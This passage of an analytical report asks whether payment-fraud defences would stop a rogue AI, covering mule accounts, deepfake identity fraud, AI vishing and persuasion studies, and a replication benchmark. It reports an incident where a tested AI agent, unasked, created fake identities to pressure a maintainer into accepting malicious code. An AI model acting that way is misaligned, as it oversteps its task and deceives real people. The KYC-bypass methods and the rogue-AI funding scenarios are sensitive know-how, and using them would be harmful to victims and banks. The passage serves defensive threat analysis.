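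A recall would have had a good chance of working in the first ten minutes and some chance within the first hour. Once the money had been split up, the victim's bank would have needed the first receiving bank to tell it where the money had gone, and then three more banks to act. Much of the money could have been saved only if the victim had reported the fraud within minutes or a bank had acted on its own suspicion.

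Frontier Economics found that, in claims under the reimbursement requirement, receiving banks returned 16 per cent of the value of refundable claims, and returned something in 28 per cent of cases. Large banks that had belonged to the voluntary refund code got back 19 per cent of the value, while small firms got back 5 or 6 per cent. Frontier suggests that large banks may spot fraud and contact the receiving bank sooner. It has no figures from before the requirement, so it can't tell whether the requirement improved recovery.

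The FBI's 58 per cent freeze rate is far higher than the British figure, but it covers only the thefts the bureau's Recovery Asset Team tries to stop, which averaged about $300,000 in 2025. The British figure also covers ordinary claims but leaves out foreign accounts and exchanges, where banks probably recover less.

Moving money through more accounts doesn't always help the thief. Suppose each bank along the way has a 30 per cent chance of freezing the money before it moves on. Then 70 per cent of thefts get past one mule account, 49 per cent get past two and 34 per cent get past three. A long chain defeats banks that wait for a victim's report, but it gives banks that monitor incoming payments more chances to notice the theft. The thief also has to find and pay more mules.

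### How banks look for mules

Banks find mule accounts mainly by their behaviour. If a student's account normally holds £200, then receives £9,000 from a stranger and is empty ten minutes later, monitoring software should give it a high risk score. The bank can then hold the incoming payment or freeze the account. Several British banks now also trace links between accounts to find second-generation mules, who receive the money from the first mule. Some banks freeze the whole receiving account even when they think its owner was deceived, which can leave an innocent person without money for rent.

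Some PSPs also use information from scam-baiting, in which someone poses as a victim until the scammer supplies an account number. This could work well against an attacker that contacts people in bulk. If an AI system approached a million people, some of them would be decoys, and it would have to replace each account it revealed to them.

Confirmation of Payee checks the name on the receiving account before the victim pays. The payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name the payer gave fits the account, then tells the payer whether it matches, nearly matches or doesn't match. The payer decides whether to go on. The service now covers around 99 per cent of Faster Payments transactions.

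A match shows only that the account has that name. If a fake bank employee tells a customer to pay "our security officer, J. Harris", and the mule is called J. Harris, the check will reassure the customer. Impersonating a known supplier is harder, because the payer already knows what name to expect. The thief has to explain the mismatch, perhaps by blaming a parent company, or open an account in the supplier's name, which would pass the check. The check therefore depends on how carefully banks identify new customers.

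Each bank sees only its own accounts, so if one bank closes a mule's account, the mule can open another elsewhere. One small payment service provider described repeatedly blocking the same people as "endless". If banks shared data, the first bank could warn the others about a name, a device or an account that had received stolen money.

Frontier Economics reports three obstacles to sharing: it is worth little until most firms take part, smaller firms may pay more than they gain, and attempts to make it compulsory have stalled, so nobody is coordinating it. To illustrate the first obstacle, suppose half of all banks take part and all banks are the same size. Both banks in a transfer would then belong to the scheme only 25 per cent of the time, and all three banks in a three-bank chain would belong 12.5 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of banks took part, these figures would rise to 81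 and 73 per cent. The first banks to join therefore bear the cost for little benefit, so each has reason to wait for the others.

### Opening an account in someone else's name

A thief who can't recruit a mule can try to invent one. Most banks now let people open accounts by phone, with checks along these lines:

1. The applicant photographs a passport or identity card. Software checks its layout and security features, and whether the printed details are consistent.
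2. The applicant takes a selfie or a short video. Software compares the face with the photo on the document and scores how well they match.
3. A liveness test looks for evidence of a real person in front of the camera. It may ask the applicant to blink or turn their head, or it may examine the image for signs of a screen, a mask or artificial generation.

An attacker can try to beat a liveness test in two ways. One is to hold something up to the camera, such as a photo or another phone. The other, called injection, is to bypass the camera and feed a false image or video straight into the software. Asking the applicant to blink defeats a printed photo but not injected video of a face that blinks on request, so the bank also has to confirm that the pictures came from a real camera on a phone nobody has tampered with.

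In June 2026 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, a government body, warned banks about AI-generated copies of people's faces. According to ETV Bharat's *AI-Generated Deepfake Being Used To Bypass KYC, Facial Authentication* (2026), fraudsters draw people into video calls and record them blinking, speaking and turning their heads, then use AI tools to turn the recordings into a moving replica. The centre said such replicas may pass liveness tests "where adequate deepfake detection safeguards are absent". The warning applies only to banks that lack those safeguards, and it doesn't estimate how many do.

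In the best-documented case, an Amsterdam court in June 2026 sentenced a 34-year-old man to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, for opening accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reported the trial in March. The court put the number of accounts at 47, according to Security.nl's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*.

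He had obtained some of the identity documents by advertising an Amsterdam flat on a sales website and asking would-be tenants for a copy of their ID. Security.nl describes three ways in which he then prepared the images:

- He submitted a selfie that blended his own face with the one on the document.
- He put a different photo of the real person on the document, taken from social media or an earlier data leak.
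- He replaced the document's photo with a blend of the two faces.

Blending works because a blend resembles both people and the software accepts any match above a threshold. Security.nl's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank* reports that prosecutors called it an injection attack.

The bank discovered the fraud because one account mistakenly paired a woman's passport with a man's selfie. It began to investigate in May 2025 and then found the other accounts. The mismatched account was already open, so the online checks had evidently missed a difference that anyone looking at the two pictures would have seen.

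Much of the evidence against him depended on his having a body. The court noted that the face shape, hair and beard in the images matched his, and that the backgrounds included recognisable places where he had stayed in three countries. iProov (2026), which sells face verification and so benefits from such stories, reports that officers found envelopes of debit cards and PINs in his car, and that cameras filmed him paying in cash. An AI system could generate a new face and background for every application. It would still leave other traces, such as repeated use of the same device or editing tool, and somebody would have to collect any cards.

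Banks could make this kind of fraud much harder by reading the chip in a modern passport. The chip holds a copy of the photo with the issuing country's digital signature, so changing the printed picture achieves nothing. A thief who has only a scan of the passport has no chip to present. Like a passkey, this check relies on having an object rather than looking like someone. Applicants need both a chipped document and a phone that can read it. If a bank lets people who lack either one submit a photograph instead, a thief can do the same.

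DNB, the Dutch central bank, says that after customers pass the identity check, a bank must also monitor them continuously and report unusual transactions. Even a perfect deepfake would not make an account look normal when £9,000 arrives and leaves within ten minutes. Still, criminals used the ABN AMRO accounts for bank impersonation fraud and cash withdrawals, so monitoring did not stop all of them in time.

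### The cryptocurrency exit

Whether anyone can freeze stolen cryptocurrency depends on who controls it. An exchange can block withdrawals of coins held in its accounts, much as a bank can. Exchanges that follow anti-money-laundering rules also check their customers' identities, so the police may learn the name on the account.

Stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, allow a second kind of freeze. The companies that issue the largest ones can block an address so that the coins there can't move, even if no exchange holds them. But the issuer first has to learn which address holds stolen money, and the thief can swap the coins for another currency in minutes.

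Bitcoin has no issuer that could block an address. Whoever has the secret key to a bitcoin wallet can spend its contents. Investigators can follow the payments because the ledger is public, but they have to wait until the thief uses an exchange or another company that will cooperate.

The thief may not need a mule to get this far. In many cryptocurrency scams the victim opens an account at an exchange, passes the identity check with their own face and documents, buys the coins and sends them to the thief's wallet. The exchange has correctly identified its customer, and every account in the chain belongs to the victim. Some British PSPs respond by blocking or restricting payments to exchanges, although the reimbursement requirement gives them no direct reason to.

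Getting victims to pay in cryptocurrency works better on consumers than on companies. Someone who thinks they are investing in cryptocurrency expects to use an exchange, but an accounts clerk paying for steel does not. Thieves who impersonate suppliers therefore usually need a bank account to receive the money first.

### Whether this is the harder step for an AI

An AI system without a legal identity can use a bank account only by paying or deceiving a mule, stealing a login or faking a customer.

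At the scale METR imagined, a rogue AI would commit about 1,240 BEC thefts a year, averaging $123,000 each. If each new personal account could pass on $5,000 before a bank stepped in, one theft would take 25 accounts and a year's thefts would take 31,000. That is two and a half times the number of mules that British banks disrupted in 2025, and the Amsterdam man managed 47. Business accounts attract less attention when they receive large sums. If each could pass on $50,000, about 3,700 would be enough for the year. Both limits are guesses, but they show that the attacker's income depends on how quickly banks react to a new account as well as on how many people it deceives.

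Recruiting people can be easy. NL Times' *Amsterdam man opened nearly 50 bank accounts* reports that the defendant told the court he had answered a TikTok post offering easy work, and that a contact he knew only as "Mick" then offered him cryptocurrency for photos and videos of himself. He had an obvious motive to blame somebody else, and the court convicted him. Blik op Nieuws' *Man (38) verdacht van oplichting bank blijft langer vastzitten* reports that police later arrested a 38-year-old as a suspected accomplice. Whether or not the defendant's account is true, nothing he described Mick doing required a human.

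Recruits can be caught, and they can inform on whoever hired them. They can also keep the money, since a fraudster is unlikely to sue for it. But arresting them might not stop an AI system. Blik op Nieuws' *Twee verdachten aangehouden in onderzoek naar nieuwe vorm van bankhelpdeskfraude* describes a Dutch case from autumn 2026 that shows the difficulty. A gang used AI to make dozens of recorded messages in different voices, warning people of suspicious activity on their accounts. Anyone who pressed 1 reached a supposed bank employee, who persuaded them to install an app and hold their bank card against the phone. The app passed the card's contactless signal to an accomplice waiting at a cash machine. Police counted about 170 victims and €380,000 in losses in three weeks.

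The gang had automated the opening of each call but still needed people to withdraw the money from cash machines. The police said that arresting these people often has little lasting effect because gangs replace them easily, so they went after those in charge and arrested a man they suspect of running both the technology and the accomplices. If software had been in charge, there would have been no leader to arrest. The police could still have seized its servers, but that would have stopped it only if it had no copies elsewhere.

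This weakens the argument that an AI's need for human helpers makes it vulnerable. Arrests make recruitment slower and more expensive, but an organiser that can't go to prison has less reason to stop when its helpers are caught.

Cryptocurrency changes the problem more than recruitment does. Any program can create a wallet in a moment, without a name or a bank's permission. Human thieves usually want things like houses and cars, so most of them eventually have to convert their coins to ordinary money, and an exchange may then ask who they are. A rogue AI would mainly want computing power, and could skip that conversion if a supplier accepted cryptocurrency without checking who was buying.

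Receiving the money should therefore be much harder for an AI that steals from companies than for one that persuades consumers to buy cryptocurrency and send it. For the second kind, the last identity check might come from the business that rents it computers, and payment rules don't require that business to verify who its customers are.

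## How fast AI attackers adapt compared with institutions

An AI system that persuades consumers to buy and send cryptocurrency doesn't need a mule account, but it must hold a convincing conversation. Researchers have tested how well software does this, first in staged phone calls and more recently against professional persuaders.

### Automated scam calls

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, a system that makes vishing (voice phishing) calls with no human operator. One program turns the victim's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. The researchers built it from services that anyone can buy.

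Researchers recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant received some public facts about the company and some secrets, then answered three calls without knowing that software was making them. Two of the calls were harmless. In the other, the software tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. The researchers split the participants into four groups of 60 and warned each group more strongly than the last.

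| Instructions to the group | Share who gave up the secret |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 77 per cent |
| Don't disclose sensitive information to unknown callers | 58 per cent |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 38 per cent |
| Phone attackers have already hit this company, and staff must protect its information | 33 per cent |

Overall, 124 people (52 per cent) gave up the secret. Warnings helped a great deal, but a third of the most strongly warned group still revealed it to the caller.

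Many people gave up the secret even though something seemed off. Afterwards, 82 per cent said they had realised immediately or within a few exchanges that they were talking to an AI. At least 81 people, a third of the total, must therefore have noticed the AI and still given up the secret. The AI, ViKing, paused before replying, a clue missing from the recorded clips that Bhatti and colleagues played to their listeners. Honest companies also use automated callers, so people who recognise an AI may not realise that the call is a fraud.

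Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 48 put the caller off without refusing. They offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked for an email to the company's general address, and ViKing hung up. Both responses move the request to another channel, as a callback does, but nobody called a number already on file. When one participant asked for the caller's phone number, ViKing made one up and said it understood the need for verification. A real attacker could have given a working number and answered the call itself.

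The secrets were fictitious, so participants lost nothing by revealing them, and the study had no human callers for comparison. ViKing also gave up easily because it was instructed not to insist. Its language model dates from late 2023, so the 52 per cent is a poor guide to what a current system could do.

A scam call cost about $0.39 on average, or $0.50 to $1.16 per successful call, depending on how strongly the researchers had warned the participants. The $123,000 lost in an average business email compromise complaint would pay for about 315,000 calls.

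Badhe (2025), in *ScamAgents*, tested a system that plans a scam over a whole conversation. The conversations were in text, and the victims were simple programs scripted to be compliant, sceptical or cautious. Across five kinds of scam and three language models, the system completed every step in 43 to 74 per cent of conversations. Each model did worst at impersonating authorities such as the police or the tax office.

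A conversation counted as a failure if the language model refused to continue or lost track of the conversation. The completion rates therefore measure how often the software could finish a scam script, and are weak evidence of whether a person would have believed it. Five human raters scored the software's dialogues 3.6 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 3.9 for transcripts of real scam calls.

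### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence about persuasion. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

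In the first three experiments, the AI or human persuader tried to change someone's opinion on a British policy question. The AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary members of the public, the top performers from a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

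In the fourth experiment, eighteen fundraisers competed with an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to persuade people to donate to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. After the conversation, each person could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

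The AI's advantage on policy questions seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

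An AI system may therefore lose much of this advantage on the phone, where it can't speak much faster than a person without sounding strange. This is a guess, because the study tested only text. The advantage could remain in scams conducted by message, like the one that began the Fideuram theft. Even an AI that was only as persuasive as a good human persuader could talk to thousands of people at once.

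Persuading someone to give pennies to a well-known charity is also much easier than persuading them to hand over their savings. The participants had volunteered for a paid study and could lose at most £1. Hackenburg and colleagues add that being persuasive doesn't guarantee an audience, because messaging platforms control who can open an account.

The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Fading over months doesn't help a victim who pays the same afternoon. Whether a payment hold helps depends on how much the persuasion fades within four days, which a follow-up months later can't show.

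### From conversations to a working operation

Criminals are already running AI conversations on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with AI personas, while advertising the service as fully human. Users paid to keep chatting. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas running on Anthropic's model Claude talked to at least 25,000 people and handled about 2.36 million messages. Matching that volume would take about 350 people, each writing one message a minute for eight hours every day.

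The studio still needed human workers, but automation had reduced their work to the moments when users wanted proof that they were talking to a real person. It mixed one real person into the feed for roughly every three AI personas, and paid these people to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which made the apps seem authentic.

A criminal group that leaves almost all the work to AI would best test the two views of payment defences, and this case comes close. But it doesn't show how such a group would fare against a callback or a bank's fraud team, because users paid through the apps for a service they thought was real. The studio did have to fool app store reviewers, and it hid some of the apps' features from them.

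A rogue AI would also have to obtain accounts and computers. AISI's RepliBench is a set of 20 tests of the abilities a system would need to copy itself across the internet, including passing the identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent.

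That rate combines different tasks, so it doesn't show how often the models passed an identity check. They did best at simplified versions of the early steps (obtaining money and computing power) and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, but models have improved since then, so that judgement may be out of date. Even a system that reliably passed identity checks would have to keep its account open while stolen money moved through it.

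### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing tried to deceive a real person without being asked to. The agents were working on cybersecurity challenges with access to the internet. AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without some of its safeguards.

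In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by inserting malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer noticed that the code was malicious and refused.

AISI knows of no real-world harm from the incident but is treating it as a serious security matter, according to Out-Law News, a legal news service. AISI writes in its technical paper that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, as quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI.

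The refusal shows that a person can resist a pressure campaign by a recent AI system. Unlike many fraud victims, the maintainer could read the code, and malicious code is still malicious however many people vouch for it. A clerk who calls a supplier on a known number has a similar advantage.

But this was one attempt on one maintainer, and an agent that tried many projects might find a less careful maintainer. Maintainers also expect bad code from strangers and lose little by rejecting it, whereas a clerk who holds up a supplier's payment may delay a delivery. And because the agent wasn't trying to get money, the incident didn't test any of the defences that apply after a payment is sent.

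None of these cases is a confirmed fraud by an AI system acting without human direction. ViKing and ScamAgents were experiments, people ran the dating apps, and AISI's agent stole nothing. Such a fraud could also go unrecognised, because a bank may never learn whether a person or a program carried it out.

### Sixteen months of rule-making

The Payment Systems Regulator published its policy on refunds in June 2023, and the reimbursement requirement took effect 16 months later, in October 2024. AI systems changed a great deal in that time. METR's time horizon for AI models has doubled about every six and a half months since 2019, and more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

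| Doubling time | Doublings in 16 months | A one-hour horizon would become |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | about 2.5 | nearly 6 hours |
| 4 months | 4 | 16 hours |

METR's measure is based on software tasks, however, and a model that can complete longer programming tasks isn't necessarily better at deceiving people. ViKing's successful calls lasted about 90 seconds on average, so task length did not limit it. A longer horizon would help more with the slow parts of a fraud, such as recruiting money mules or waiting months to use a planted phone number.

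Banks also responded faster than the sixteen-month figure suggests. They knew the final rules about nine months before the start date, and some had begun improving their checks by then. The rules also cover new tactics without having to be rewritten.

Some of the slowest changes did not depend on legislation. Reporters fooled a bank's voice authentication in February 2023, and several banks were still using the technology 42 months later, though no law stopped them from replacing it sooner. Forty-two months is more than six doublings at METR's slower rate.

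### New tactics against new detection models

Banks can change most of their defences without new legislation. A bank can retrain its fraud-detection software on recent thefts, or lower a payment limit, without outside approval. How much this helps depends on how quickly banks make these changes, and they have little reason to publish a timetable that thieves could use.

Suppose a fraudster uses one tactic until the bank learns to block it, then switches to another that works equally well. Suppose also that a gang needs 14 days to write a new script and train its callers, while an AI system needs six hours to switch. The table shows the share of time each has a working tactic.

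| Time the bank takes to block a tactic (illustrative) | Gang | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 42 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 2 days | 13 per cent | 89 per cent |
| Half a day | 3 per cent | 67 per cent |

The bank's cut in response time from ten days to two keeps the gang out of action most of the time but barely disrupts the AI system. This is the strongest version of the argument that today's defences work only against attackers who adapt at human speed. A bank could have an excellent record against gangs simply because it learns faster than they do.

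Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that already works in a fast loop of this kind, though for espionage rather than fraud. The group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until it went undetected. People stepped in mainly to adjust the process.

Fraudsters would find this loop harder to copy. Spies can run a commercial security product on their own computers and test against it as often as they like, but fraudsters can't get a copy of a bank's detection model. They have to test a new tactic with a real payment, and may lose a mule account if it fails. If replacing the account takes three days, the AI system needs three days to switch tactics, however quickly it can write a new script. Against a bank that responds in two days, it would then have a working tactic 40 per cent of the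 time instead of 89 per cent.

The table also assumes that attackers never run out of equally good tactics, which favours them. Only a limited number of stories can plausibly explain why someone should move their savings to a stranger's account. A new story may also leave the same traces as the old one, such as a large first payment to an account that empties within minutes.

Banks also face a delay, because they can retrain their software only on thefts they know about. Someone tricked by a fake bank employee may report the theft the next morning, so the bank could respond within two days. But investment scams take so long to surface that even a bank that retrained its software every night would still be learning from last year's scams, unless it spotted the receiving accounts some other way.

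Only defences that recognise specific tactics have to keep up as attackers change them. Callbacks, passkeys and fixed daily limits don't need updating when an attacker invents a new story.

### Whether evidence from human criminals carries over

Almost all the evidence about payment defences comes from thefts by people, who have to pay staff and may go to prison. A defence can reduce these thefts by making each attempt less likely to succeed, or by making fraud so unrewarding that people attempt it less often. The deterrent effect may disappear when the attacker is an AI system that spends very little on each attempt.

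Suppose gangs make 10,000 attempts a year and 2 per cent succeed, giving 200 thefts. A new check cuts the success rate to 1 per cent. Half the attempts no longer cover the callers' wages, so the gangs drop them. The remaining 5,000 attempts produce 50 thefts, and the bank reports that the check has reduced fraud by 75 per cent.

An AI system that pays $0.39 a call has much less reason to cut back. If it made all 10,000 attempts, it would succeed 100 times, so the check would only halve its thefts. If it made 40,000, it would succeed 400 times, twice as many times as the gangs did before the check existed, even though the check would work equally well on each attempt in every case.

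Loss totals can't separate these effects, because they count thefts and not attempts. This applies to the fall in British impersonation losses and to the 21 per cent fall that Frontier Economics measured after the refund rule. A more useful figure is the share of attempted scams that one large payment firm detected in time, which was 53 per cent by value. That share doesn't depend on the number of attempts unless they overwhelm the firm's staff, but it could still fall if AI systems coached victims better than people do.

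To judge whether a defence would stop a rogue AI, it is therefore more useful to know why it works against criminals than how well it has worked. If it works because the attacker lacks something that no amount of cheap labour can supply, the evidence from criminals should also apply to a rogue AI.

| Defence | Why it stops human criminals | Whether the evidence carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Callback, passkey | They don't control the supplier's phone line or the customer's device | Yes, where people follow the procedure and account recovery is equally secure |
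| Daily limit | It caps every customer's payments | Yes for each victim, but not for the total across many victims |
| Monitoring of receiving accounts | Replacing a closed account takes time and a willing or deceived person | Mostly, unless fake identities become easy to use |
| Payment hold | The victim has time away from them, and bank staff have time to call | Partly, because software can stay in touch with every victim and flood the staff with alerts |
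| Voice authentication | Few of them bother to clone a customer's voice | No |
| Prosecution | They fear prison | Only for human accomplices |

Evidence about criminals should become more relevant to rogue AI as criminals automate. A gang that uses AI callers at $0.39 a call has less reason to limit its attempts, so its success rate would be a better guide to what a rogue AI could do. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the gang would have leaders to arrest and would want to spend the money. Banks could learn from such cases if they recorded failed attempts as well as losses, and noted whether software had made the calls.

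An AI system may also have weaknesses that human criminals don't. One ViKing caller, speaking to a participant called Erika, introduced itself as Erika. Another, which was supposed to know the chief executive, read out the words "insert CEO's name here". Current models would probably make fewer mistakes like these, but copies of one model tend to share whatever weaknesses remain. Human callers have different habits, so catching one does little to expose the others. If a bank found a reliable sign of one AI caller, it might be able to recognise every copy until the system changed its behaviour.

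Companies that run AI models can also stop misuse by banning accounts. Anthropic banned the studio's Claude accounts and warned the other developers whose models the studio was using. That would work against a rogue AI that depended on a company's servers. If the AI ran on computers it had rented itself, there would be no such account to ban, and stopping it would depend on finding those computers or cutting off the money that paid for them.
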